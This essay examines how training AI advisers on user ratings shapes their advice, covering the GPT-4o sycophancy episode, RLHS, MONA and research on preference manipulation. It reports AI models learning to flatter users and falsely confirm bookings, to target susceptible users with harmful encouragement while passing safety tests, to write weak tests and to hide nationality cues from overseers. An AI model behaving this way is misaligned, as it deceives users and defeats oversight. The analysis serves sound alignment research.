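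Thirty-five people expressed surprise in their written reactions, and one reported feeling "a little gross". Asked about their use of AI in general, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 about the right amount, and 4 less than they would like. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for judgements and decisions, the most common answer. Seven wanted to use AI more.

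Anthropic says it wants people who rely on Claude to endorse that reliance on reflection, and this is one of the few studies to have prompted such reflection. The results are mixed and come from a small, unusual group. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, and the participants were heavy users willing to upload years of private conversations. Nobody checked whether the 19 changed their behaviour.

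The charts may also have shaped the answers. They divided people's questions into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most of us would prefer a taller bar above the second label. The researchers avoided suggesting that AI use was harmful, but they had no comparison group and didn't ask how satisfied people were beforehand, so we can't tell how much of the dissatisfaction came from the data and how much from the labels. Showing a second group the same data under labels such as "Quick answer" and "Long discussion" could help separate the two.

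An adviser can be partly responsible for people's reliance on it. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a flattering, a contrarian or a balanced chatbot. People asked for judgements and decisions in 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the contrarian one, but only 4.4% to the balanced one. A company that treats such requests as proof of trust may be measuring how its model's manner affects users.

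### When later approval is good evidence

Approval counts for more when the advisee knows what influenced her. Suppose Leila moved from Leeds to Oslo on an adviser's recommendation and later learns that the adviser earned a fee for every recruit. If she says that she should have been told, but that she loves the work and has made close friends, she still approves of the move knowing about the fee. If she starts to wonder whether she ever wanted to leave Leeds, her earlier approval depended on not knowing about it.

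Disclosure alone is a weak test, though. The old clown knew exactly how his father had shaped him and was grateful anyway. A cult member may be able to describe every technique the cult used on her and be glad it used them.

In these cases, we need a judge whom the advice didn't shape. The clown approved only after his father had broken his legs. The boy he was before that would surely have objected, and a brother who escaped the same treatment might have too. Before recommending anything, Leila's adviser could ask her to write down what would make the next ten years go well. If Oslo turns out well by both that list and the values she has at 40, her approval is much better evidence that the advice was good than if it turns out well only by the values she acquired there.

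It would be too strict to require that every earlier self of the advisee agree with the advice. A man who spent years planning revenge on his brother may be grateful to the friend who talked him out of it, even though he would once have called that friend a traitor. The advice may have been excellent, but his gratitude isn't enough to show it. We would also want to know, for instance, whether he now sleeps better and sees more of his family.

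Developers can check for this problem on a larger scale. Formal work on AI training treats it as a reward that the system can influence. To measure how serious it is for advice, a company could record what users want before its model says anything, randomly vary which of two reasonable options the model recommends, and ask everyone a year later whether the advice was good. If both groups praise the advice they happened to get, the company shouldn't use that praise to decide which option its model recommends.

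## What a model learns from ratings given before and after the outcome is known

Waiting a year to ask people about advice is slow, so companies mostly ask them right away. But when Ana rates advice before acting on it, she has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser has just influenced that guess.

Suppose adviser A tells Ana that her bakery has a 90% chance of finding enough customers, not 30%, and she believes it. She then expects to gain 96,000 more from opening at once, though the bakery is no more likely to find customers. Adviser B suggests a market stall, which does improve her prospects, but only by 35,500. If Ana's rating follows her expectations, an adviser who wants a high rating gains more by exaggerating than by suggesting the stall.

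A language model can learn to exaggerate without anyone intending it. Some of its replies will be a little rosier than the facts, and when those replies score well, training makes similar ones more likely. Useful replies also score well, so the model learns both to help people and to raise their hopes.

Now suppose people rate A's advice after a year. About 70% of those who opened at once would have lost money, whatever A had told them. Exaggerating would no longer help A's ratings, and it would hurt them by persuading more people to open.

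### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

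OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, none of its pre-release checks tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions. The company had therefore relied on the immediate verdict both to train the model and to check it. A model that has learned to win immediate approval will probably do well on a test that measures the same thing.

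In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier the same week, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later post, it also promised to block releases over issues such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and the company called its own explanation an early assessment. To measure that effect, it would have to train two models that differ only in whether they use the new signal.

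*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI replies in effect that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, because people give a thumbs-down to faults they have noticed, but a thumbs-up may only mean they haven't noticed any.

### Training on simulated users

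Researchers had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small, safety-trained Llama model from Meta. They had other models play its users and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained it on those ratings, and repeated the process over several rounds.

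In one of their four settings, the model tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. They then gave their ratings believing they had a booking when they didn't. In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, to leave out the risks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

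In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their backgrounds and gave them that encouragement, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would have offered little protection.

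Neither remedy they tried was reliable. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the model began talking people out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

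These experiments show what behavior a model can learn when raters reward it, but not how often real people reward such behavior. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, and they admit that one setting was unrealistic. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

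Later studies have found effects of very different sizes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. After training, one model's sales pitches beat its earlier ones in about 56% of simulated comparisons, and real people preferred the new pitches at almost the same rate (520 of 925 comparisons). The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the other.

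*Who's in Charge?* includes a test of a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as ones that make someone's moral judgements for them. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected those the reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much. A reward that also covers honesty and harm may therefore offset some of the pressure towards such replies that thumbs-up ratings alone would create.

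The size of the effect probably depends on how much the model gains by misleading people. A sales pitch can win customers by being better written, but in the booking simulation an honest reply usually earned a poor rating. Confidence can also make a false answer more appealing. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), readers preferred deceptive answers more often when the model was more committed to defending them. Training on preferences increased that commitment but barely changed what the model reported believing.

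*Position*, which proposes a well-being mode, argues that commercial incentives add to the pressure, because companies that charge by usage or aim to retain users profit from keeping people satisfied in the moment.

### Letting raters see what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters what the advice led to before they rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and it would expose people to the effects of bad advice, so the researchers simulate the consequences instead. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It has five steps:

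1. The model advises a real or simulated person.
2. That person decides what to do.
3. A *world model*, which is a model used to predict events, simulates what happens next.
4. A rater sees the simulated result and judges the advice.
5. Training uses these judgements in the same way as ordinary ratings.

To explain why this should help, Liang and colleagues define a foresight value and a hindsight value. In simplified notation, these are

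foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from w

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether enough people want Ana's bread, and z is Ana's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things will go for her on average if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. E is the average over possible states of the world, weighted by their probabilities. The foresight value takes those probabilities from b(z), Ana's beliefs after hearing the advice, while the hindsight value takes them from w, the world model's estimate.

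Advice works by changing z, which affects both Ana's actions and her beliefs b(z). It can therefore raise the foresight value by leading her to act more wisely or by making her more hopeful. It can raise the hindsight value only by changing what she does.

This requires w to be independent of the advice, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's input. Otherwise, an adviser's claim that the bakery was certain to succeed might sway the model's prediction as well as Ana's.

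The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. A suitable purchase scores +1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The customer believes whatever the model tells her.

| | Score the customer expects | Score with an accurate simulator | Score if the simulator wrongly reports 8K in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
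| Model claims that one has 8K | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Model admits that none has 8K | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false claim earns a higher reward than honesty if the reward is the score the customer expects, but a lower one with either simulator. The simulator would have to be wrong more than half the time before lying earned more. Training with a simulator that inaccurate could still teach the model to give poor advice, but misleading the customer couldn't make the simulator any less accurate.

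Liang and colleagues also prove that a long enough simulation captures nearly everything that matters, as long as later results count for less. If γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, N is the number of steps simulated, and r₁ and r₀ are the best and worst possible results of a single step, then stopping early changes the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − γ).

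For example, if each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, stopping after a year leaves out at most about 25% of what could be at stake, and stopping after three years leaves out about 2%. Discounting this steeply is harmless for advice about buying a television, but it would treat most of a pension as worth almost nothing.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that recommended restaurants, online courses and products in an online shop. Each setting had ten categories, such as Italian food for the restaurants and televisions for the shop. The customer chose among three options, which differed in price and in eight features. The chatbot could look up the features, but the customer could learn them only by asking. Some entries were blank, and in those cases the chatbot should have said it didn't know.

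The researchers told each customer which feature to insist on, and scored the choice as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer chose nothing.
- U = −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature.
- U = (lowest price of any suitable option) / (price paid) if it had the feature.

In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, one priced at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. A third television cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that this one had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

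The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. Two small Llama models served as the chatbots, and a larger one played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes. In the shop, training one of the chatbots on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, utility was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, although that model was less accurate. The results for restaurants and courses showed the same pattern.

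Hindsight training in the shop also made a model slightly more accurate on unrelated questions. On one test of whether models can spot made-up answers, a Llama model scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after hindsight training. When Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) published the work at a computational linguistics conference, they again reported that the benefits carried over to other tasks.

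A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), helps explain what the model trained on immediate ratings had learned. It varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
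|---|---|---|
| Product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggest that the model could still tell the products apart but had stopped reporting the difference.

The most harmful statements after training were true but misleading, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns that didn't mention its risks. A company that checked only whether each sentence was true would miss them. Before training, such statements were associated with a loss of 0.49 in customers' utility. Afterwards the loss was 0.89, larger than for claims made without evidence.

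### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tried the shop with 200 people in the United States. Each person shopped for one product with a required feature and was randomly assigned a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or with hindsight. Participants asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, a choice the researchers used to measure regret.

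| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The people who used the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing, yet they were as satisfied at first as the people who used the second. A company would need about 6,200 customers per chatbot to detect a difference as small as 0.05 in the first rating, and it would then choose the worse chatbot. It would need only 26 customers per chatbot to detect the difference in utility.

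Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot were somewhat informative, because people who rated it higher had usually made better choices. Ratings of the other chatbot had no clear relationship to the quality of people's choices. Immediate ratings may therefore work best for advisers who are already honest, even though we need them most for detecting those who aren't.

The results also weaken the case against immediate ratings a little. Simulated customers gave very high ratings to chatbots that exaggerated, but real customers weren't clearly happier with the exaggerating chatbot than with the honest one. If real people had supplied the training ratings, the pressure to exaggerate might have been weaker, though their ratings wouldn't have discouraged exaggeration.

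Liang and colleagues compared their simulated raters with real people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The simulated rater preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a rater that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still get this result about once in 18 attempts.

### Harder decisions than buying a television

Whether the television had 8K was already settled when the chatbot gave its advice, so learning this later reveals a hidden fact, and chance plays almost no part. A single run of Ana's simulator, by contrast, might show her a full shop or an empty one, and outcome bias could then affect the reward.

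More simulations won't necessarily solve this if raters only say which result they prefer. Suppose some advice leaves people 10 points better off in 70% of simulations and 100 points worse off in the other 30%, an average loss of 23 points. A rater who compares one simulated result at a time with doing nothing will prefer the advice in 70% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons would score the advice above doing nothing. Raters would need to see the whole range of results, or at least say how much better or worse each one is.

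People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so they couldn't find out if the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product. Buyers learned only about the product they had bought. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which scores 0.81, and would have been pleased to find that the racks adjusted.

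In simulations, the researchers also showed raters the facts about every option, which would expose this mistake. Real life rarely allows such a comparison. If Leila moves to Oslo, she won't find out what her next ten years in Leeds would have been like, and a simulator could only estimate this.

Outcomes and informed endorsement can also seldom conflict in the shop, because the researchers told people what to want. Anyone who must have 8K and knows the facts will endorse buying the cheapest television that has it. But a good salesperson might point out that a customer won't notice the difference from her sofa and sell her a cheaper set. She might be grateful for years, yet her purchase would score −1 under the formula. A better test would let people bring their own requirements and change them for good reasons.

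The theory similarly assumes that a person's preferences are fixed. Raters know both what the adviser said and what happened. Hiding the conversation from the simulator prevents the advice from changing the simulated facts, but the advice can still change how raters feel about them. If an adviser has persuaded Leila that independence matters more than family, she may rate a simulated life in Oslo highly for that reason.

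Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, and suggest tailoring simulations to each person's preferences and risk tolerance. Tailoring would make it harder to keep the simulator independent of the advice. In the shop, the relevant facts came from a table of features. Leila's savings, her closeness to her sister and how homesick she gets would probably come out in conversation, so a simulator that couldn't read the conversation wouldn't know about them. Developers could show it only Leila's side, but she might be repeating what the adviser had told her. It would be safer to ask her to describe her life and what she wants from it before the adviser says anything.

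## What a model learns when rewarded for outcomes or for predicted endorsement

Suppose a developer rewards a model for real outcomes instead of simulated ones. Leila talks to the model one evening about moving to Oslo, and it sends her 20 replies. A year later she says the move was a mistake. One reply may be to blame, perhaps the one that assured her she could fly home every month, though the model hadn't asked what she would earn. But the cause may also be a bullying manager no adviser could have known about.

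*Credit assignment* is working out which action deserves the credit or blame for a later result. Anderson and colleagues consider it a central obstacle to training models for well-being. The longer developers wait for results, the fewer and noisier those results are, and the more training comes to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

### Tracing a result to a reply

The simplest method gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a common version. The model attempts the same task several times, each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, and

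credit = (result − average result) / standard deviation of the results.

If one attempt in four succeeds, everything the model wrote in that attempt gets a credit of 1.73, and everything in the other three gets −0.58. A useful question, a mistake and its later correction all get the same credit if they occur in the same attempt. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

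This works for booking flights because a simulated customer can make the same request four times. Leila can't repeat her move to Oslo, so the developer has to compare her with other people, whose lives differ in many other ways.

With enough conversations, bad replies will still stand out, because they appear more often in conversations that end badly. But suppose asking about salary raises the chance that a move works out from 50% to 52%. By the formula used earlier for Ana's advisers, the developer would need about 9,800 conversations with that question and 9,800 without it to detect the difference.

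Judging advice by its outcomes also requires deciding whether the advice caused them. *Who's in Charge?* instructed its AI classifier to count regret only when users connected it to what the AI had said or done. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counted, but "I made a terrible decision last week" did not. This rule avoids blaming the AI for everything that goes wrong in users' lives, but it misses users who never notice the AI's influence.

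Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of more precise feedback. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping people live with uncertainty, inviting them to consider someone else's point of view, or comforting them without endorsing what they did. Developers can score a reply immediately, but researchers first have to show that replies with these features lead to better results, and the link may weaken once developers train a model on the scores. For example, the model could learn to invite every user to consider the other person's point of view, even a woman whose sister is stealing from her.

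*MICA* (2026), a study of long emotional-support conversations, tested different mixtures of credit for individual turns and credit shared across a group. Models did best on a test of long conversations when turn-level credit had a weight of 50–70%. Their scores on single-turn tests barely changed, so a developer using only those tests would have missed the improvement.

A more expensive option is to train another model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. Each reply then gets credit for the change in the prediction. *TRACE* (2026) cites earlier work that applied this idea to reasoning problems, where each step earned credit for raising the chance of a correct answer. For Leila it might look like this:

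| Point in the conversation | Predicted chance that the move works out | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reply | 50% | – |
| Model asks about her savings | 60% | +0.10 |
| Model says Oslo will change her life | 30% | −0.30 |
| Model withdraws this and asks about her sister | 70% | +0.40 |
| A year later, the move has worked out | 100% | +0.30 |

The credits add up to 0.50, which is the final result minus the first prediction. A wrong prediction in the middle would shift credit between replies without changing the total. Anderson and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping, a technique with this property, because it gives more frequent feedback without changing which behaviour receives the most total reward.

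That protection disappears if nobody follows up with Leila and the last prediction is used in place of the result. The model can then get a higher reward by sounding like advisers whose clients did well. The predictor also needs many known results to learn from, and somebody still has to define what it means for a move to work out.

The most expensive option is to collect results for whole conversations and train the model to prefer those that led to less regret or more clarity. This avoids having to divide the credit among replies. But the developer has to wait for the results and may have already replaced the model by the time they arrive. Comparing conversations can also favour harmful advice, as comparing single simulated results can.

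### Winning often and losing badly

Suppose a piece of advice leaves nine people in ten better off by 10 and the tenth worse off by 200. Its average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, but it beats doing nothing in 90% of comparisons.

The usual kind of reward model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a Bradley-Terry model, learns only from how often each side wins. To fit these comparisons, it needs a score difference d that satisfies

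1/(1 + e^−d) = 0.9, so e^d = 9 and d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

The reward model therefore scores the advice 2.2 points above doing nothing, and training pushes the language model to give that advice more often. The score would be the same if the tenth person lost 20 or two million. If the developer instead trained the reward model to predict the numerical results with the smallest squared error, it would learn the average, −11, and training would push the language model to give the advice less often.

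Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when people's comparisons depend on something missing from the reward model's input, the model ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. We can see the effect by adding a cautious piece of advice that always gains people 2.

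| | Average result | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Risky advice | −11 | 90% |
| Cautious advice | +2 | 55% |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 5% |

The option that is worst on average wins the most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank options correctly by their averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons usually give the right order if chance affects every option in the same way. They are more likely to mislead when one option carries a rare but large loss, as many investments and operations do.

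*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) shows that some ways of learning from comparisons have much better worst cases than standard RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that learn a range of scores for each reply and mark down replies with wide ranges. In their test on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. A wide range could warn a developer that the risky advice affects people very differently, but comparisons still wouldn't reveal how much the unlucky ones lose.

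Developers need numbers to learn how much better one reply is than another, but most results of advice don't come with any. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to get the better of two replies. Each of the more than 25,000 judgements took only about 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, though some advantage is unsurprising because the test also consisted of amounts.

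The raters didn't pay anything or live with the consequences of the replies. A developer could instead ask advisees a year later how much they would have paid for different advice. Rich people can offer more, so Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's answers by how much those answers usually vary. This makes sense when raters all judge similar replies, but among real advisees it would give someone choosing a restaurant as much weight as someone choosing a heart operation.

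Averages can mislead too. If the large loss affects only one person in 1,000 and the developer follows 500 people, there is a 61% chance that none of them will suffer it. Developers may also want to cap extreme answers so that one exaggeration can't dominate the average, but capping losses at 50 would make the risky advice appear to gain people 4 on average.

### Easy goals and safe advice

Even with accurate numbers and correctly assigned credit, a model can raise its score in ways that don't help people.

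If the reward is the share of people who reach their goals, a model can increase its reward by steering people towards easy goals. When Ana says she wants to open a bakery, it might persuade her that she would be happier baking for friends at weekends, and get the full reward when she does. That could be good advice, but the model would learn to give it even when it wasn't. Recording Ana's goal before the conversation would help, but she might have good reasons to change it.

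If the developer penalises regret or harm, the model learns to be cautious. Suppose moves like Leila's leave people 30 points better off in 60% of cases and 20 points worse off in the other 40%, for an average gain of 10. A developer who counted only the losses would score moving at −8 and staying at 0, so the model would learn to tell everyone to stay. This error is easy to make because people who regret moving can blame the advice they followed, but people who were advised not to apply for a job rarely trace the dull decade that followed to that advice.

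If the reward is approval, the model has another option, which is to change what people approve of.

### Which version of a person to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces this problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up content with habits that would have horrified her at the start.

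In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a system acts, the world changes, and a fixed function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring function change as well, partly in response to what the system does. The designer then has to choose which version of the function to use.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob would now score the first showing at −100, but as a believer he would score each later one at +100. If each showing gets the score Bob would give it at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two, and positive from the third on. The system will therefore convert him if its training counts scores far enough into the future. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with two possible sets of preferences, the same happens whenever the changed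 person would give higher scores in the long run.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants to reward advice for its long-term effects. Rewarding shorter-term effects instead removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. For instance, a system trained only on the next click will choose clickbait, because its reward doesn't include the trust it loses later.

| Whose preferences count | Attraction | Example of failure |
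|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | That person is living through it | Bob's later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the start | Changing people's minds seems to earn nothing | Derek becomes a poet and hates it |
| The person's at the end | People often learn from experience | Converting Bob pays off immediately |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't choose them | A therapy chatbot gets no credit for improving someone's outlook |
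| Those of every version of the person the system could bring about | No version ends up worse off | The system may have to do nothing |

The failure of initial preferences is the most surprising. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that served only this ambition would push him to write poetry even after he had come to hate it. Initial preferences can also trap people. If Bob had already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would have tried to keep him believing them.

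Judging a system by a person's final preferences gives it the most freedom to manipulate, because the person's earlier preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this approach, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

The paper examines eight standards, and each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The paper's own proposal, in the last row of the table, allows the system to do only what every version of the person that could arise would prefer to having no system. Bob's views on the conspiracy theories before and after his conversion would never agree, so the system would have to leave him alone.

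We also can't tell good influence from bad by looking at the scores. When a friend talks a man out of revenge, the man objects at first and approves afterwards, so the scores change the same way they do when the conspiracy theories influence Bob.

The examples are invented, and the analysis assumes that we know everyone's preferences and how they would change. Later work fills some of these gaps. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers populations whose norms change, rather than a single user. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and proposes that changes to them should rest on accurate beliefs, survive reflection and be free of manipulation. This gives Alice's assistant a reason to favour her first request if it expresses a lasting value and the fast food is a passing want. The framework is less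 helpful if Alice has thought it over and decided that she prefers fast food.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how conversations with AI affect people's values. Participants talked briefly to one of three commercial models, which acted as a thinking partner and did not push a view. Immediately afterwards, their stated values had moved towards personal concerns, especially their own success and status, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with a control group. By the last measurement, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far their values had moved, so asking users about the model probably wouldn't reveal the effect.

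A developer who asks for endorsement right after a conversation may therefore get a judgment based on values that will soon fade. Waiting would have solved the problem in this study, but it would not solve Leila's, because a longer wait gives her more time to become attached to whichever life she chose.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Another approach is to stop rewarding the model for later results altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed such a method at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a success at the end increases the reward for the steps that led to it. Under MONA,

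reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that poor programs could pass. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

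In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The model trained with MONA did not convey nationality this way.

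An adviser could do something similar over several conversations. In January it persuades Ana that a quiet year would be enough, and in December it gets a high score because she had one. If training uses the December score to reward the January conversation, it will favour this strategy. Under MONA, the January advice earns approval only if the overseer thinks a quiet year would be good for her.

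A model trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves initially looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, which they thought ordinary monitoring could handle. They also say MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because flattering someone takes only one step.

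Liang and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their shopping experiments, where raters who saw simulated results trained a more honest chatbot than raters who had to guess them. Farquhar and colleagues reply that developers should deal with sycophancy in other ways, because rewarding results can bring back longer schemes. They demonstrated this in their loan experiment. When approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, which swayed the copy.

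The two findings are compatible, because in both experiments training went wrong when the model could sway whoever determined its score. In the shop, the forecast came from a customer who had just heard the sales pitch, while the result came from a table of features that the chatbot couldn't alter. With the loans, the result came from a decision-maker that had read the model's summary, and a separate AI rater made the forecast.

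| | The advice can easily sway it | The advice can't easily sway it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Leila's own guess, just after the conversation | A forecast by a careers adviser who checks the facts independently |
| Result | Leila's approval ten years later | Whether the Oslo company still exists after a year |

Developers should prefer the right-hand column, whether it gives them a forecast or a result, but for advice it is never completely safe. Most results depend on what the advisee decides, which advice is meant to influence. An overseer can also be fooled, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its overseer too optimistic.

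They list ways of producing approval, ordered by safety. The safest is to use the overseer's own prediction, while playing out the real consequences removes the protection entirely. Hiring better forecasters falls in between. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, leading the overseer to reward the trick without understanding it. How much approval can safely depend on results is still an open question. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) investigates it in a simple simulated world.

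### AI judges that predict endorsement

No company could hire a careers adviser to check millions of conversations, so the overseer would usually be another AI model. A developer could give it Leila's description of her life, the facts about Oslo and the advice she received, then ask whether that advice would have her informed endorsement. The instructions could draw on companies' existing standards, such as Anthropic's aim that people should endorse their reliance on Claude. The overseer could score each reply within seconds, which would avoid the wait for outcomes and much of the credit-assignment problem.

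But these scores are useful only if the judge predicts endorsement well. Researchers could check this with the test proposed earlier for doctors, which compares their recommendations with what patients choose after using a decision aid. The researchers would have to look beyond overall accuracy, because if 80% of informed patients with a slipped disc chose surgery, a judge that always predicted surgery would be right 80% of the time but wrong about everyone who preferred to wait.

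Researchers could also use ratings from people who have acted on advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports a two-week study that recorded 182 conversations between eight people and AI models. Participants rated 71 of these twice, the second time about 44 hours after the first. When their trust in a reply changed, it usually fell, and trust was the only quality with a statistically significant change. Some people changed their ratings after seeing how the advice worked, for example by cooking a recipe. Such data could help to validate a judge, but eight people are far too few, and two days is too short to find out how a move to Norway turns out.

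*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method for predicting which of two replies a particular person will prefer. The model uses that person's earlier choices, along with their explanations or data on how they used the interface. It first predicts whether they will have a preference, and then which reply they will choose. The method predicts the immediate verdict, so a judge that copied Leila's tastes perfectly would also copy any weakness she has for flattery.

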